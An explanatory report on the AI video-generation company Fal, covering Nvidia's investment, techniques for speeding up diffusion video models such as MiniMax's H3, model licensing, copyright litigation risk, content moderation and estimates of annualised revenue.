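Nvidia is both a shareholder in Fal and its main chip supplier, so some of the money it invests can return to it as sales. Suppose it put $100 million into the Series F, and Fal spent all of it on renting Nvidia GPUs. The cloud companies would keep part of the rent to cover electricity, buildings, staff and profit. If 60% went towards the chips, Nvidia would get $60 million back as sales. It would also own about 0.6% of Fal.

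The objection to such deals is that they can make demand for Nvidia's chips look stronger than it is. The $60 million counts as revenue for Nvidia, although Nvidia supplied the money. If Fal later failed, Nvidia would in effect have given away those chips. Nvidia may also be willing to pay more for Fal's shares than other investors would, because it profits from Fal's spending even if the shares do badly. That would make its investment weaker evidence that Fal is worth $16 billion.

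There are good replies to the concern that Nvidia invested in Fal to create demand for its own chips. Bessemer led the round, and neither Bessemer nor T. Rowe Price makes chips. Fal was also turning away work from paying customers, so it needed more GPUs whether or not Nvidia invested. And when chip production limits sales, Nvidia can sell its chips to other customers, so it has little reason to pay Fal to buy them.

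The last reply became weaker during 2026. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia had begun to guarantee a minimum income to some of the smaller cloud companies that rent out its GPUs. Nvidia makes up any shortfall and takes a share of any income above the minimum. The guarantee makes it easier for these companies to borrow money for GPUs. Nvidia would have little reason to offer it if every potential buyer could already pay, so some of its sales probably did depend on its support.

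The Lambda contract has a similar effect. Lambda buys Nvidia's GPUs and rents them out, and Nvidia is also a Lambda customer, through a $1.5 billion contract. The contract does provide 18,000 GPUs for Nvidia's own researchers.

Nothing public shows that Fal rents from a cloud company with one of these guarantees, or that Nvidia gives Fal earlier access to chips. The size of Nvidia's investment isn't public, so it is impossible to tell how much it affected the price of the round. The greater danger for Nvidia is that if demand for AI video fell, Fal would rent fewer GPUs and Nvidia's stake in Fal would lose value at the same time.

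## How Fal makes video models run faster

When Fal can't rent more GPUs, it can still serve more customers by generating more videos with the ones it has. Its best-known attempt at this is H3 Max, a faster version of MiniMax's H3 that Fal released in August 2026. Fal has published little about how H3 Max works, but anyone can download the original H3, and outside engineers have measured in detail what speeds it up.

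### How a diffusion model makes a video

H3 refines random noise into a video through denoising steps, and a guide by the chip maker AMD (2026) describes the parts involved. A text encoder, itself a language model, first converts the shop's description into numbers. The rest of H3 then works on a compressed version of the video, called a latent, because the full video has far too many pixels to process directly. A separate network, the decoder, later expands the latent into frames.

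H3 divides the latent into small pieces called tokens. Engineers at the open-source project vLLM (2026) counted 58,758 tokens of video, sound and text for a ten-second clip. The finished clip has 243 frames and about 251 million pixels, so each video token stands for more than 4,000 pixels.

At first, the video and sound tokens contain only noise. A 50-layer network called a transformer processes all the tokens together and estimates how to change them to get closer to a real video that fits the description. H3 makes part of that change and then runs the transformer again. Making the whole change at once would produce a blur, because the same noise could become many different videos and the first estimate is roughly their average. The first few steps settle the layout of the scene, and later steps can fill in the detail. H3's default schedule has 50 points, including the start and end, so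 it runs the transformer 49 times.

In every layer, an operation called attention compares each token with all the others and moves information between them. This keeps the laces on the boots the same from the first frame to the last and matches a footstep to its sound. After the last pass, the decoders produce the frames and the soundtrack, and ordinary software packs them into a video file.

The time this takes is roughly:

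denoising time = steps × passes per step × computation per pass / effective chip speed

A chip's effective speed is its theoretical speed multiplied by its utilisation, the share of that speed the program uses. vLLM's engineers measured 49 denoising passes of 1.057 seconds each for a ten-second clip on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Denoising took 51.8 of the request's 56.9 seconds.

Longer clips take disproportionately more computation. Doubling a clip's length doubles the number of tokens, and attention compares each token with twice as many others, so it makes four times as many comparisons. The rest of the transformer processes each token separately, so its computation only doubles.

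Fal's product page *MiniMax H3 Max video generator* shows the combined effect. H3 Max takes 2.46 seconds to denoise a five-second clip, 7.55 seconds for a ten-second clip and 15.17 seconds for a fifteen-second clip. The formula 1.15*L* + 1.31*L*², where *L* is the clip's length in units of five seconds, matches all three times to within 1%. On this rough fit, the squared term accounts for about half the time for a five-second clip and more than three-quarters for a fifteen-second one.

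### Fewer steps and fewer passes

The biggest speedup comes from distillation, which trains a copy of the model, the student, to do in a few steps what the original does in dozens. FastH3, the FastVideo project's student of H3, needs four passes instead of 49. Its training method requires the student's videos to be statistically similar to the original's as a group, but not to reproduce them individually.

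With FastH3, vLLM's engineers cut the denoising time for a ten-second clip to 5.5 seconds. They used a different prompt and software version from the 51.8-second test, so the two times don't give an exact speed-up. The whole request took about 8.7 seconds, including about three for decoding, moving the frames off the GPUs and packing the file. Those stages had been only a small share of the wait when denoising was slower.

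A student with few steps has fewer chances to correct its mistakes, and it can lose fine texture or produce less varied videos. *MiniMax H3*, a guide to running the model with the open-source program SGLang, recommends an eight-step version over a four-step one when fine detail matters more than speed. vLLM's engineers have not yet completed a matched quality comparison between FastH3 and the original, and don't claim the two are equally good.

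A second saving applies to models that run the transformer twice in each step, once with the description and once without it. The program then exaggerates the difference between the two estimates:

final estimate = estimate without description + *w* × (estimate with description − estimate without it)

A higher *w* makes the video follow the description more closely. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, doubles the computation. Engineers can train a model to produce the combined estimate in a single pass, which halves the computation, but customers then usually can't adjust *w*. Further training can also disturb the built-in guidance, so that the model follows prompts less well.

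The released H3 already needs only one pass per step, as vLLM's count of 49 passes shows, so savings on guidance can't explain any of H3 Max's advantage over the original.

### Better kernels and lower precision

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. Simple kernels often spend more time reading numbers from memory and writing results back than calculating. Engineers can fuse several operations into one kernel, which reads the numbers once, performs all the operations and writes the result once.

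In LMSYS's *MiniMax-H3 on 8×H200* (2026), a set of tests by the organisation behind SGLang, one fused kernel ran 12 times as fast as the separate operations it replaced. The whole model ran only 1.85 to 1.95 times as fast as with Diffusers, a widely used library for such models, because most of the time is spent on large multiplications that were already efficient. vLLM's engineers achieved 1.45 times the speed of Diffusers on newer chips. Fused kernels do the same calculation mathematically, but differences in rounding can alter small details of a video.

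Lower precision means storing and multiplying numbers with fewer digits. H3's weights use 16 bits each, and recent Nvidia chips can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. The speedup for a whole model can be much smaller. When vLLM's engineers converted most of H3's weights to 8 bits, generation became only 5% faster, though peak memory use fell by 39%. In a separate test, they left the weights at 16 bits and used 8-bit numbers only inside attention. This made generation 21% faster, but the videos differed noticeably from the originals.

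### Skipping part of the work

Neighbouring denoising steps often produce similar results inside the transformer, so a cache can save and reuse them. In LMSYS's tests, the program ran the beginning of each pass and measured how much had changed since the last full pass. If the change was small, it skipped most of the remaining layers and used the saved result.

Sparse attention skips some comparisons instead. The program quickly estimates which groups of tokens matter most to each other and ignores the rest. LMSYS tested versions that dropped 75% and 80% of the groups.

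| Setting | Time for a five-second clip | Similarity to the full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Full calculation | 39.67 seconds | 1.00 |
| Cautious reuse of results | 28.02 seconds | 0.90 |
| Frequent reuse of results | 18.13 seconds | 0.80 |
| Sparse attention, dropping 75% | 30.90 seconds | 0.80 |
| Frequent reuse and sparse attention, dropping 80% | 14.68 seconds | 0.76 |

The similarity score, SSIM, compares two videos frame by frame, and a score of 1 means they are identical. It is an imperfect guide to quality because a different but equally good video would get a low score. Sparse attention helped more with longer clips. Dropping 75% made a ten-second clip 1.46 times as fast and a five-second clip 1.28 times as fast.

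These savings don't simply multiply with those from distillation. LMSYS ran the first four steps in full before using its cache, and started sparse attention only after ten, so a four-step model would finish before either began. Sparse attention can still help such a model if the model is trained to use it. With a version of FastH3 trained this way, vLLM's engineers cut the time to generate a ten-second clip from 9.8 to 7.3 seconds, a factor of 1.35. MiniMax also built H3 to support sparse attention, but left that support out of its first open release.

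Nvidia's researchers have tried another way to reduce the computation, by having H3 make a rough draft at low resolution in four steps and a different model sharpen it in three more. *NVIDIA H3 Super Acceleration*, a report by ComfyUI Wiki (2026), gives a time of 6.85 seconds for a five-second clip on one GB200, against 152.3 seconds for the full calculation with SGLang. At those speeds, one GB200 would make about 525 clips an hour instead of 24. But the second model can change textures, motion and sound, so the result can differ from what H3 would have made on its own.

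### Splitting one clip across several chips

Eight chips can share a clip by each processing an eighth of its tokens, but attention is harder to split because it needs every token. H3's attention has 56 parts, called heads, that make their comparisons separately. Before each attention operation, the chips exchange data so that every chip has all the tokens for seven of the heads. Afterwards they swap the results back.

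Splitting a clip across chips doesn't change the calculation, so it needn't affect quality, but the chips must spend time exchanging data. Some engineers shorten that time by sending the data at lower precision, which introduces small errors.

Fal has confirmed only some of these methods. In its announcement, Fal credits kernel work and says that reduced precision, fewer steps and approximate calculations can damage a video. Its engineers kept an optimisation only if the model held its position in internal quality tests. Any of these three methods could have passed, so the announcement doesn't show which ones Fal used.

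| Method | What it changes in the formula | Possible cost in quality | Used in H3 Max? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Fewer steps | Less fine detail and variety | Likely, but Fal gives no step count |
| Removing the second guidance pass | Fewer passes per step | Less control over how closely the video follows the prompt | Already done in the released H3 |
| Fused kernels | Higher utilisation | Almost none | Yes, kernel work confirmed |
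| Lower precision | Faster chips | Rounding errors | Not disclosed |
| Reusing results | Less computation per pass | Changes in motion and detail | Not disclosed |
| Sparse attention | Less computation per pass | Lost links between distant parts of the clip | Not disclosed |
| Splitting a clip | More chips working at once | None, unless the chips exchange compressed data | Not disclosed |

### Where H3 Max's speed comes from

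Fal's researchers started with H3's weights, which MiniMax offers under its own licence, and trained the model further, a step called post-training. They added new data to make videos look better and follow the description more closely. Fal's *MiniMax H3 vs. MiniMax H3 Max* (2026) reports that much of the computing power went on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training adjusts the weights to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The researchers chose tasks whose results a program could check.

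The engineers who run H3 Max worked on it during its development, so they could influence its design. Fal trained and served the model on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems, each of which links 72 GPUs.

Fal claims that H3 Max has about 35 times the throughput of MiniMax's own service. Part of the explanation is higher utilisation, which Andreessen Horowitz, a Fal investor, says Fal raised from 30–40% to 70–80%. Using the middle of each range, that accounts for a factor of about 2.1 (75 / 35). The remaining factor of roughly 16 (35 / 2.1) has to come from fewer steps, less work per step or differences in hardware. Using the ends of the ranges instead, the remaining factor could be between 13 and 20.

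Known methods could account for a 16-fold speedup. Cutting the number of passes from 49 to four would make a model about 12 times faster, and the sparse attention that vLLM's engineers tested would make it another 1.35 times faster, for a total of about 16.5. Fal may have used a different combination. It found the GB200 up to twice as fast per chip as its previous hardware, and MiniMax may be using older chips. If hardware contributed a factor of two, the other methods would need to contribute only a factor of eight, which an eight-step model with sparse attention could achieve.

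The figure of 35 is also uncertain. A longer announcement by Fal gives 2.78 seconds for H3 Max and 53.20 seconds for the original, which is a factor of 19. Design Arena, a site that ranks AI models by users' votes, measured a factor of more than 50. A chart in the longer announcement shows about 2.4 seconds for H3 Max and over a minute for the original. Since 35 times 2.4 is 84 seconds, Fal probably took the 35 from the data behind that chart. If so, it compares how long customers wait and is little guide to how many videos each chip produces. If the factor is 19, fewer steps and less work would have to explain a factor of only about nine.

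Fal claims on its product page that the original H3, without Fal's post-training, runs about 15 times as fast on Fal's systems as on MiniMax's. Better software alone is unlikely to explain that. LMSYS's most aggressive settings made H3 only 6.24 times as fast as Diffusers on the same chips, and they visibly changed the videos. MiniMax's service may use fewer or slower chips for each clip, or its times may include waiting in a queue. Whatever the reason, it would also inflate the figure of 35.

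### Three seconds, 1.5 seconds and Nvidia's 1.653

Published times for generating a five-second H3 Max clip range from about 1.5 to 3 seconds. The 3-second figure covers the customer's whole wait, which Fal measured at 2.78 seconds. The 1.5-second figure most likely refers to H3 Max Turbo, a faster version that Fal timed at 1.54 seconds in September. That time covers only denoising, which takes 2.46 seconds with the ordinary H3 Max.

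The shop's customers might wait a little longer than either figure because Fal's system can rewrite each prompt before generating the video. By default, the system decides how much to rewrite, which usually adds about a second. At the highest-quality setting, rewriting can take up to 30 seconds.

Two weeks after H3 Max came out, Nvidia's researchers released Sol-H3, which makes a five-second clip in 1.653 seconds. According to King of Computer Media's *NVIDIA and SANA Release MiniMax Sol-H3 Acceleration Solution* (2026), an article on a Taiwanese technology site, Sol-H3 used four steps on eight B300 chips. The original 50-step schedule took 18.25 seconds to make the same clip on the same chips. The researchers took the median of three runs, with the model already loaded and warmed up, and counted text encoding, denoising and decoding but not packing the video file.

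| System | Chips | Time for a five-second clip | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original H3 (LMSYS) | 8 H200 | 39.67 seconds | Generation |
| Original H3 (Nvidia) | 8 B300 | 18.25 seconds | Encoding, denoising and decoding |
| FastH3 (vLLM) | 8 B300 | 4.4 to 4.6 seconds | From request to finished file |
| Sol-H3 | 8 B300 | 1.653 seconds | Encoding, denoising and decoding |
| H3 Max | GB200, number not disclosed | 2.46 seconds | Denoising |
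| H3 Max | GB200, number not disclosed | 2.78 seconds | The customer's whole wait |
| H3 Max Turbo | Not disclosed | 1.54 seconds | Denoising |

All these clips were 1344 by 768 pixels, but their times still aren't directly comparable. MiniMax warns developers to compare times only when the model version, request, number of steps and quality level are the same. Sol-H3's time also excludes preparing the finished file. In vLLM's tests on the same type of machine, moving the frames and packing the file took 0.93 seconds. Adding that would bring Sol-H3 to about 2.6 seconds and remove much of its apparent lead over H3 Max.

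Sol-H3 weakens the idea that nobody else can match Fal's speed. Nvidia released the code under a licence that allows other companies to use it commercially, and the platform Reactor offered the service from the first day. If Fal had a lead at this level of speed, it lasted about two weeks.

These times measure latency, which is how long one clip takes, but not throughput, which is how many clips a company can make with its chips in a given time. Sol-H3 took 2.918 seconds on four B300s, so doubling the chips made it only 1.77 times as fast. A company that used eight chips together on one clip at a time could make about 2,180 clips an hour. If it split them into two groups of four, each customer would wait over a second longer, but the company would make about 2,470 clips an hour, or 13% more.

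Fal hasn't disclosed how many GPUs it uses to generate each H3 Max clip. If it uses one, a wait of 2.78 seconds would be remarkable. If it uses eight, each clip takes about 22 seconds of GPU time, more than Sol-H3 needs. The customer waits the same time either way, but the GPU time per clip determines how many customers Fal can serve with a given number of chips.

### Quality rankings

Fal also tested the quality of H3 Max's videos by having people compare them with those of twelve other models. They preferred H3 Max overall, for following the prompt and for appearance. Fal chose the prompts and ran the test, so independent rankings are better evidence. Two of these, from Design Arena and the testing firm Artificial Analysis, also put H3 Max first for turning a picture into a video, which is what the shop needs.

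Design Arena and Artificial Analysis both use Elo scores, which convert a difference in points into an expected share of wins. On Design Arena, H3 Max scored 1,341 and the original H3 scored 1,333. On the standard Elo scale, that eight-point difference means voters would prefer H3 Max about 51% of the time. In Artificial Analysis's ranking of videos with sound, H3 Max scored 1,204 and H3 scored 1,185, which gives H3 Max an expected win rate of about 53%. The margin of error for H3 Max was about 11 points either way.

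These results support Fal's claim that it sped up H3 without making it worse. The two models are almost tied, so the results are weak evidence that Fal made H3 much better. H3 Max also had fewer options at launch. In late August it offered at most 768p, so customers who wanted 2K or 4K video had to use the original H3. Fal had added 1080p by 8 September.

Fal then did the same with a model from another company. In October 2026 it released FLUX 3 Max, which it built with Black Forest Labs, the German developer of the FLUX models. In Fal's own comparison, FLUX 3 Max made a ten-second clip in 12.45 seconds, while Seedance 2.5, a model by the Chinese company ByteDance, took 277.80 seconds. FLUX 3 Max was about 22 times faster, but the models ran on different systems, and Fal doesn't control how ByteDance runs Seedance.

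The gain was smaller over the original FLUX 3, which is a fairer comparison. Fal's figure is about ten times, according to *fal's FLUX 3 Max*, a product listing on hunted.space. Artificial Analysis's ranking again suggests that the speed didn't ruin the videos, since FLUX 3 Max tied for first place in turning pictures into video. The ranking was preliminary and could change with more votes.

FLUX 3 Max is slower than H3 Max and takes more than ten seconds to make a ten-second clip. It matters to Fal's business mainly because the company's methods worked on a second model with a different design, which makes its success with H3 harder to attribute to luck.

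### Live video

If a five-second clip takes three seconds to make, a program can prepare the next clip while the current one plays, so the video never has to stop. The developer Pieter Levels used H3 Max this way to build a website that broadcasts AI video all day and turns viewers' messages into scenes.

Joining separate clips has limits because each one starts afresh. A standard video model can't keep extending a single clip either. NVIDIA's *Autoregressive Video Gen* explains that such a model works on the whole clip at once, so no part is ready until the whole clip is finished. Each step requires more computation as the clip gets longer, and viewers have no natural point at which to change the prompt.

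An autoregressive model avoids this by making the video in short blocks. It denoises one block in a few steps, shows it, and uses the earlier blocks as a guide for the next. *Live Avatar* (Huang, Guo and colleagues) used this method for videos of talking characters. With four steps per block, its 14-billion-parameter model produced 45 frames a second on five Nvidia H800 chips and could continue for more than 10,000 seconds. However, a mistake in one block can carry over into all the later ones.

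Fal's version, H3 Max Director, takes up to two minutes of earlier video into account. Customers open a live connection to Fal and can send new instructions while the video plays, instead of waiting in a queue for a file. Fal used Director for a public stream where viewers voted on what should happen next. Latent Space's *Fal’s H3 Max Live breaks the infinite videogen barrier* (2026) called the speed a breakthrough but the stream "pure slop", with no plot and poor images.

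Live video also makes it harder to keep GPUs busy. In *两天涨超20%，MiniMax要支棱起来了？*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Zhang (2026) points out that a company can queue ordinary requests and process them together, but a live stream needs its next frames immediately. Fal has to reserve chips for every open stream, even if other customers are waiting. Levels's site did not test whether anyone would pay enough to cover the cost of those chips, because Fal sponsored its computing.

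## Models from other companies: licences, payments and legal risk

Other companies trained most of the models that Fal sells. Fal's *Acceptable Use Policy* describes the service as access to AI models "developed by third parties". Fal needs the right to offer each model and may have to pay for it. A dispute over how a developer trained its model can also affect Fal.

### Who pays whom

Fal gets its models under three main arrangements, and the money probably moves differently in each.

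| Arrangement | Example | What Fal gets | Likely direction of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights under a licence | MiniMax H3 | Weights it can run and modify | From Fal to the developer, if the licence requires payment |
| Resale of a closed model | ByteDance's Seedance | Permission to sell the model's output | From Fal to the developer |
| Joint post-training | FLUX 3 Max | The developer's cooperation in improving the model | Possibly both ways |

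In the simplest case, resale, the shop pays Fal for a video and Fal passes part of the money to the model's developer. The split is not public for any of the large video models.

Stanciuc reports a newer arrangement in which Fal has begun fine-tuning video models with their makers, "sometimes in return for licensing fees or a share of revenue". This one sentence suggests that the developer pays Fal for the work, but Stanciuc was summarising Bloomberg's report and names no payer, amount or model. The developer presumably also gets something when Fal sells the improved model, since the developer is unlikely to give its own work away.

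Suppose Fal and a developer jointly tune a model, and each gives the other a hypothetical 20% of its sales of that model. If customers spend $100 through each company, Fal keeps $80 of its own sales and receives $20 from the developer's. That $20 would be unusual income for Fal because it would come from customers who never used Fal's GPUs. This would help Fal, which ran out of GPUs in the summer.

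### What MiniMax requires of a commercial host

H3's weights are free to download, but their licence is strict. Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 Commercial Use License* goes through the August 2026 text clause by clause. Atlas Cloud sells access to H3, so it has an interest in reassuring customers, but it quotes the main clauses directly.

| Condition in the community licence | How it bears on Fal |
|---|---|
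| Nobody may use the weights or their output in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea | Fal is based in San Francisco |
| A company with more than $20 million a year in revenue from its products needs MiniMax's written authorisation | Fal's reported annualised revenue is 40 times that |
| A commercial product must display the name "MiniMax H3" prominently | Fal sells its version as "MiniMax H3 Max" |
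| A host must bind its customers to MiniMax's rules on use | Fal has its own terms and use policy |
| A host must build and test safeguards against abuse, take reports and suspend repeat offenders | Fal runs filters and a reporting page |
| A host must defend MiniMax against claims that arise from the host's use of the model | Fal would pay for such claims, unless its own agreement differs |

The first two conditions mean that the community licence alone can't cover Fal. The usual alternative is a commercial licence from Comfy, which makes the ComfyUI software for running image and video models and is the only official reseller of commercial H3 licences. Those licences let a studio use H3 for its clients, but they exclude platforms that sell access to the model. Fal therefore probably has an agreement directly with MiniMax.

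MiniMax clearly approves of what Fal is doing. In Fal's announcement of H3 Max, MiniMax's H3 team wrote that it had worked closely with Fal "since day one" and called Fal a natural partner. The announcement doesn't mention a licence or payment, so it is unknown whether Fal pays a fixed fee, a share of its sales or nothing.

MiniMax's *Q&A About License* explains why the company restricted the weights but sells its own API worldwide. MiniMax can filter requests on its own servers, but it can't enforce anything once somebody has downloaded the weights. It attributes the European, British and Korean restrictions to unsettled regulation, and the American one to a copyright suit by Hollywood studios. Users in these places can apply for a licence, which MiniMax grants to those who commit to safeguards. A MiniMax employee wrote in the same discussion that applicants get access automatically, so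 the review may be lighter than officially described.

The restriction on output could matter to the boot shop, because under the community licence a video made legally in Singapore can't be used in an advertisement in Berlin. Atlas Cloud argues that API customers needn't worry, because they never accepted the community licence. That argument is convincing for MiniMax's own API. But when Fal runs the weights on its own machines, the shop's right to show the video in the United States depends on Fal's private agreement with MiniMax, which the shop can't read.

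Good relations with MiniMax also give Fal access to parts of H3 that aren't in the public download. According to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model*, MiniMax held back the component that produces 2K video and another that prepares prompts and reference material. To offer the original H3 in 2K, Fal must either send requests to MiniMax or run components that MiniMax supplied privately, so a competitor with only the public weights can't sell the same product.

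### FLUX 3

Black Forest Labs trained FLUX 3 itself. EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the one from Black Forest Labs (2026) lists no other model that FLUX 3 depends on. Hugging Face's *FLUX 3 Model Overview*, a community post, describes training on tens of millions of hours of general video, along with images and sound. The model makes clips of up to 20 seconds with synchronised audio.

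Fal contributed further training and faster inference, and the result was FLUX 3 Max. 凤凰网 lists Black Forest Labs and MiniMax as Fal's post-training partners, based on information from Fal. The fee, any revenue share and the length of the agreement are not public. It is also not known whether Black Forest Labs may offer FLUX 3 Max through other hosts.

Fal's work on FLUX 3 was harder for outsiders to copy than its work on H3, but Fal depended more on the model's developer, Black Forest Labs. Anyone could download H3 and speed it up, as Nvidia's researchers soon did. At its launch in July, FLUX 3 was available only through an API or as private weights, with an open version promised for later. If Black Forest Labs ended the agreement, Fal might have no public version to use instead.

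### Dependence on Chinese developers

The menu at the foot of Fal's website lists seven video models. Chinese companies trained four of them: PixVerse, ByteDance's Seedance, Kuaishou's Kling and Alibaba's Wan. A fifth, H3 Max, is built on MiniMax's weights. The other two are LTX 2.5, from the Israeli company Lightricks, and FLUX 3 Max. Two of the six image models listed are Chinese. The menu doesn't show how much each model earns, but these are the models that Fal wants visitors to see first.

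Fal has close relations with several of these developers. It offered Kling 3.0 on the day of its release in February 2026. According to Barchart's *fal launches Seedance 2.0 API marking a major leap in AI infrastructure*, a promotional release, ByteDance chose Fal as its enterprise partner for Seedance 2.0 and gives the company technical support. The arrangement doesn't appear to be exclusive, because Atlas Cloud also sells the model.

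Fal has good commercial reasons to rely on Chinese models. Customers want the best video for their money, and The Decoder reported that H3 was the first open-weight model to top an AI video ranking. Because its weights are open, Fal's engineers could also retrain it and speed it up, which they can't do with the closed models of OpenAI and Google.

The risk to Fal depends on whether a model is closed or open. ByteDance or Kuaishou could raise the price of a closed model, favour its own sales or withdraw the model, leaving Fal without a copy to run. MiniMax can't delete the open weights that Fal already has, but it could refuse to license the next version, and H3 Max would gradually fall behind.

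Governments could also restrict models by country of origin. If the United States did, H3 Max would probably count as Chinese, because Fal made it by further training MiniMax's weights. Customers could easily switch models, but Fal would lose its engineers' work on H3 and have to repeat much of it on another model, as it did with FLUX 3.

A rule about data would have a different effect, because Fal sends the shop's photograph to another company only if that company hosts the model. A ban on sending customer data to Chinese companies could therefore block some closed models but not H3 Max.

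### The studios' case against MiniMax

On 16 September 2025, long before H3 came out, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in a federal court in California over its video service, Hailuo. Atlas Cloud reports that on 26 May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the case.

At that stage, the judge considered only whether the studios' claims would be valid if the facts in their complaint were true, not whether those facts were true. The case then moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer the other's questions. MiniMax could have to hand over records of the films it used in training.

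The studios sued MiniMax, and Atlas Cloud's account doesn't connect Fal with the case, but the outcome could still affect Fal. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company deliberately infringed, so a loss involving 1,000 films and programmes could cost MiniMax up to $150 million. A court could also order MiniMax to stop offering certain models. Such an order might cover H3, or a version that another company had trained further, depending on the order's wording and how MiniMax trained H3.

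H3 can reproduce a trademark even when the customer isn't trying to copy anything. Atlas Cloud describes one of MiniMax's demonstration clips, in which the user supplied a photograph of a shoe and named a sportswear website as a style reference. The user didn't ask for a logo, but H3 drew a recognisable Nike swoosh. The boot shop could get a competitor's logo in its advertisement the same way.

### When a host could be liable

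US copyright law distinguishes a company that copies a work from one that helps somebody else copy it. Courts usually decide who made a copy by asking whose choice produced it, the company's or its customer's. A company that didn't make the copy can still be liable, for example if it encouraged the infringement, or if it profited directly from infringement it could have stopped.

How close Fal comes to either kind of liability depends on what it does with the model.

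| Fal's role | What a copyright owner could argue |
|---|---|
| Rents out GPUs | Very little, since the customer chooses the software and the content |
| Forwards a request to a partner | Fal earned money from the video, although another company generated it |
| Runs a developer's model | Fal's machines made the video, stored it and sent it out, and Fal charged for it |
| Trains a model further | Fal chose some of the training data and helped determine what the model can produce |

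In *Building long-term trust* (May 2026), Bonawitz, who leads trust and safety at Fal, sets out the company's view that it is closer to a cloud provider than to a social network. Bonawitz writes that Fal acts at once when it gains "actual knowledge" of a violation. The cloud comparison works well for GPU rental but is weaker for ready-made models, because Fal selects and runs them and sometimes rewrites the customer's prompt.

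"Actual knowledge" is also a term in a US copyright rule from 1998. The rule protects companies that store their users' files, if they remove infringing files once they know about them. Congress wrote the rule for uploaded files, so it probably would not protect Fal for a video that its own GPUs generated.

Fal is least like a cloud provider with H3 Max, because it added "substantial new data" when it trained MiniMax's model further, so it has to answer some questions about training data itself. Fal's announcement doesn't identify the source of that data. Nothing in it suggests that Fal used copyrighted films without permission, but if Fal did, it could face the same kind of claim as a model developer.

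Fal's standard terms, the *Terms of Service* (2026), pass much of the risk to customers. Fal doesn't promise that a video will be original or that nobody else will have rights in it. The shop must cover Fal's costs if somebody claims that the shop's photograph infringes their rights, or if a claim arises from the shop's breach of the terms or from its app's users. The terms forbid infringing uses of the output, so an infringing video could count as a breach. If the shop has a claim against Fal, it can normally recover no more than $50 or what it paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater.

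These terms bind the shop but not Disney, so a studio could sue Fal directly. Fal would then have to recover the money from its customer, and a small shop probably couldn't pay, though a large company might be able to. Large customers can also negotiate separate contracts, and a company such as Adobe may have insisted on better protection.

MiniMax promises its own API customers more legal protection. According to Atlas Cloud, the company says it will defend them against patent and copyright claims, subject to several conditions and a limit on the amount. The promise doesn't cover trademark claims, such as one over the swoosh.

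### Sexual deepfakes and other prohibited content

People can use a service that turns photographs into videos to make pornography of real people. Fal prohibits sexual images of people without their consent and any sexual material involving children. It also bans using someone's face or voice without permission to impersonate them in a commercial, defamatory or otherwise harmful way. Its other prohibitions include fraud, harassment, extreme gore and disinformation that could affect an election. Fal can suspend violators' accounts, block their internet addresses and report them to the authorities.

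The rules on consensual adult material are less clear. The use policy bans "sexually explicit content", with no exception for consensual material. Fal's *Trust & Safety* page describes a separate policy that balances openness with bans on unlawful categories, which suggests that some legal adult content is allowed. A developer building an adult service would need to ask Fal which policy applies.

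One of Fal's two kinds of filter compares hashes, which are short codes computed from files to identify them. Fal uses technology from Thorn, a child-protection charity, to check for known child abuse images, and sends reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It is also joining StopNCII.org, which lets adults register hashes of intimate pictures so that participating companies can detect copies.

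Hashes can identify only pictures that somebody has already registered. They can catch a known abuse image when a user uploads it, but not a newly generated image or an ordinary holiday photograph that somebody wants to turn into pornography. For new material, Fal relies on its second filter, OpenAI's moderation system, which estimates whether content belongs to a harmful category. Such a system can flag harmless content or miss harmful content, and Fal's page gives no figures for its accuracy.

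In its terms, Fal denies any duty to monitor what customers submit, although it runs these filters. It keeps the right to check and remove material without promising customers that it will catch everything.

US law imposes some duties whatever the contract says. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, online providers must report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, but they don't have to search for it. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. It also requires platforms built around users' posts to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Fal mainly returns files to the customers who ordered them, so that deadline is more likely to apply to a social network where someone posts the file than to Fal.

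## Revenue, prices and margins

Fal publishes its prices but not its accounts, so its revenue is known only from press reports and outside estimates. Its prices allow a rough estimate of what it earns on one video.

### Annualised revenue since 2024

In July 2025, Fal announced that its revenue had grown sixtyfold in 12 months, but gave no amount. In *Fal.ai at $95M/year growing 4,650% YoY*, an article for Sacra, Asplund estimates that annualised revenue reached $95 million that month. A sixtyfold rise to that level implies a starting point of about $1.6 million, while the growth rate in Asplund's title implies a 47.5-fold rise from $2 million. Either way, the multiple is so high because Fal sold very little in mid-2024.

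The other figures are in dollars. The one for October 2025 comes from McNamee's article in Capital Brief, an Australian business publication. McNamee calls it simply "revenue", but it fits the other figures only if it is annualised.

| Date | Annualised revenue | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $25 million | Sacra's estimate |
| July 2025 | $95 million | Sacra's estimate |
| October 2025 | $200 million | Bloomberg, according to Capital Brief |
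| End of 2025 | $285 million | Sacra's estimate |
| February 2026 | $400 million | Sacra's estimate |
| March 2026 | About $400 million | The Information, according to Rojas |
| Later in 2026 | $800 million | One unnamed person, in Bloomberg's report |

The $400 million figure has the best support because two organisations published it, although one may have relied on the other. The $800 million figure has weaker support, and Stanciuc dates it only to "earlier this year".

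If the figures are right, growth has slowed but is still very fast. Annualised revenue rose by about 23% a month between July 2025 and February 2026. If it reached $800 million in August, it rose by about 12% a month after February.

### How annualised revenue can mislead

Fal could report annualised revenue of $800 million after a single month with sales of $66.7 million. Multiplying one month's sales by 12 works well for a company whose customers pay the same subscription every month, but less well for Fal, whose customers pay mostly for what they use. Sacra reports that larger customers also commit to a certain volume by contract, but the share of revenue under such contracts is not public.

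Suppose a retailer makes 500,000 short videos for a Christmas campaign and pays Fal $200,000 in November. That adds $2.4 million to annualised revenue, even if the retailer buys nothing in December.

When a company is growing fast, its annualised revenue is also well above its actual sales over the past year. If Fal's annualised revenue reached $800 million at the end of August and grew steadily between the dates in the table, its sales over the previous 12 months would have been about $425 million.

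The figure could also understate demand. Fal limited its customers' requests in the summer, and some would presumably have bought more if it had had enough chips.

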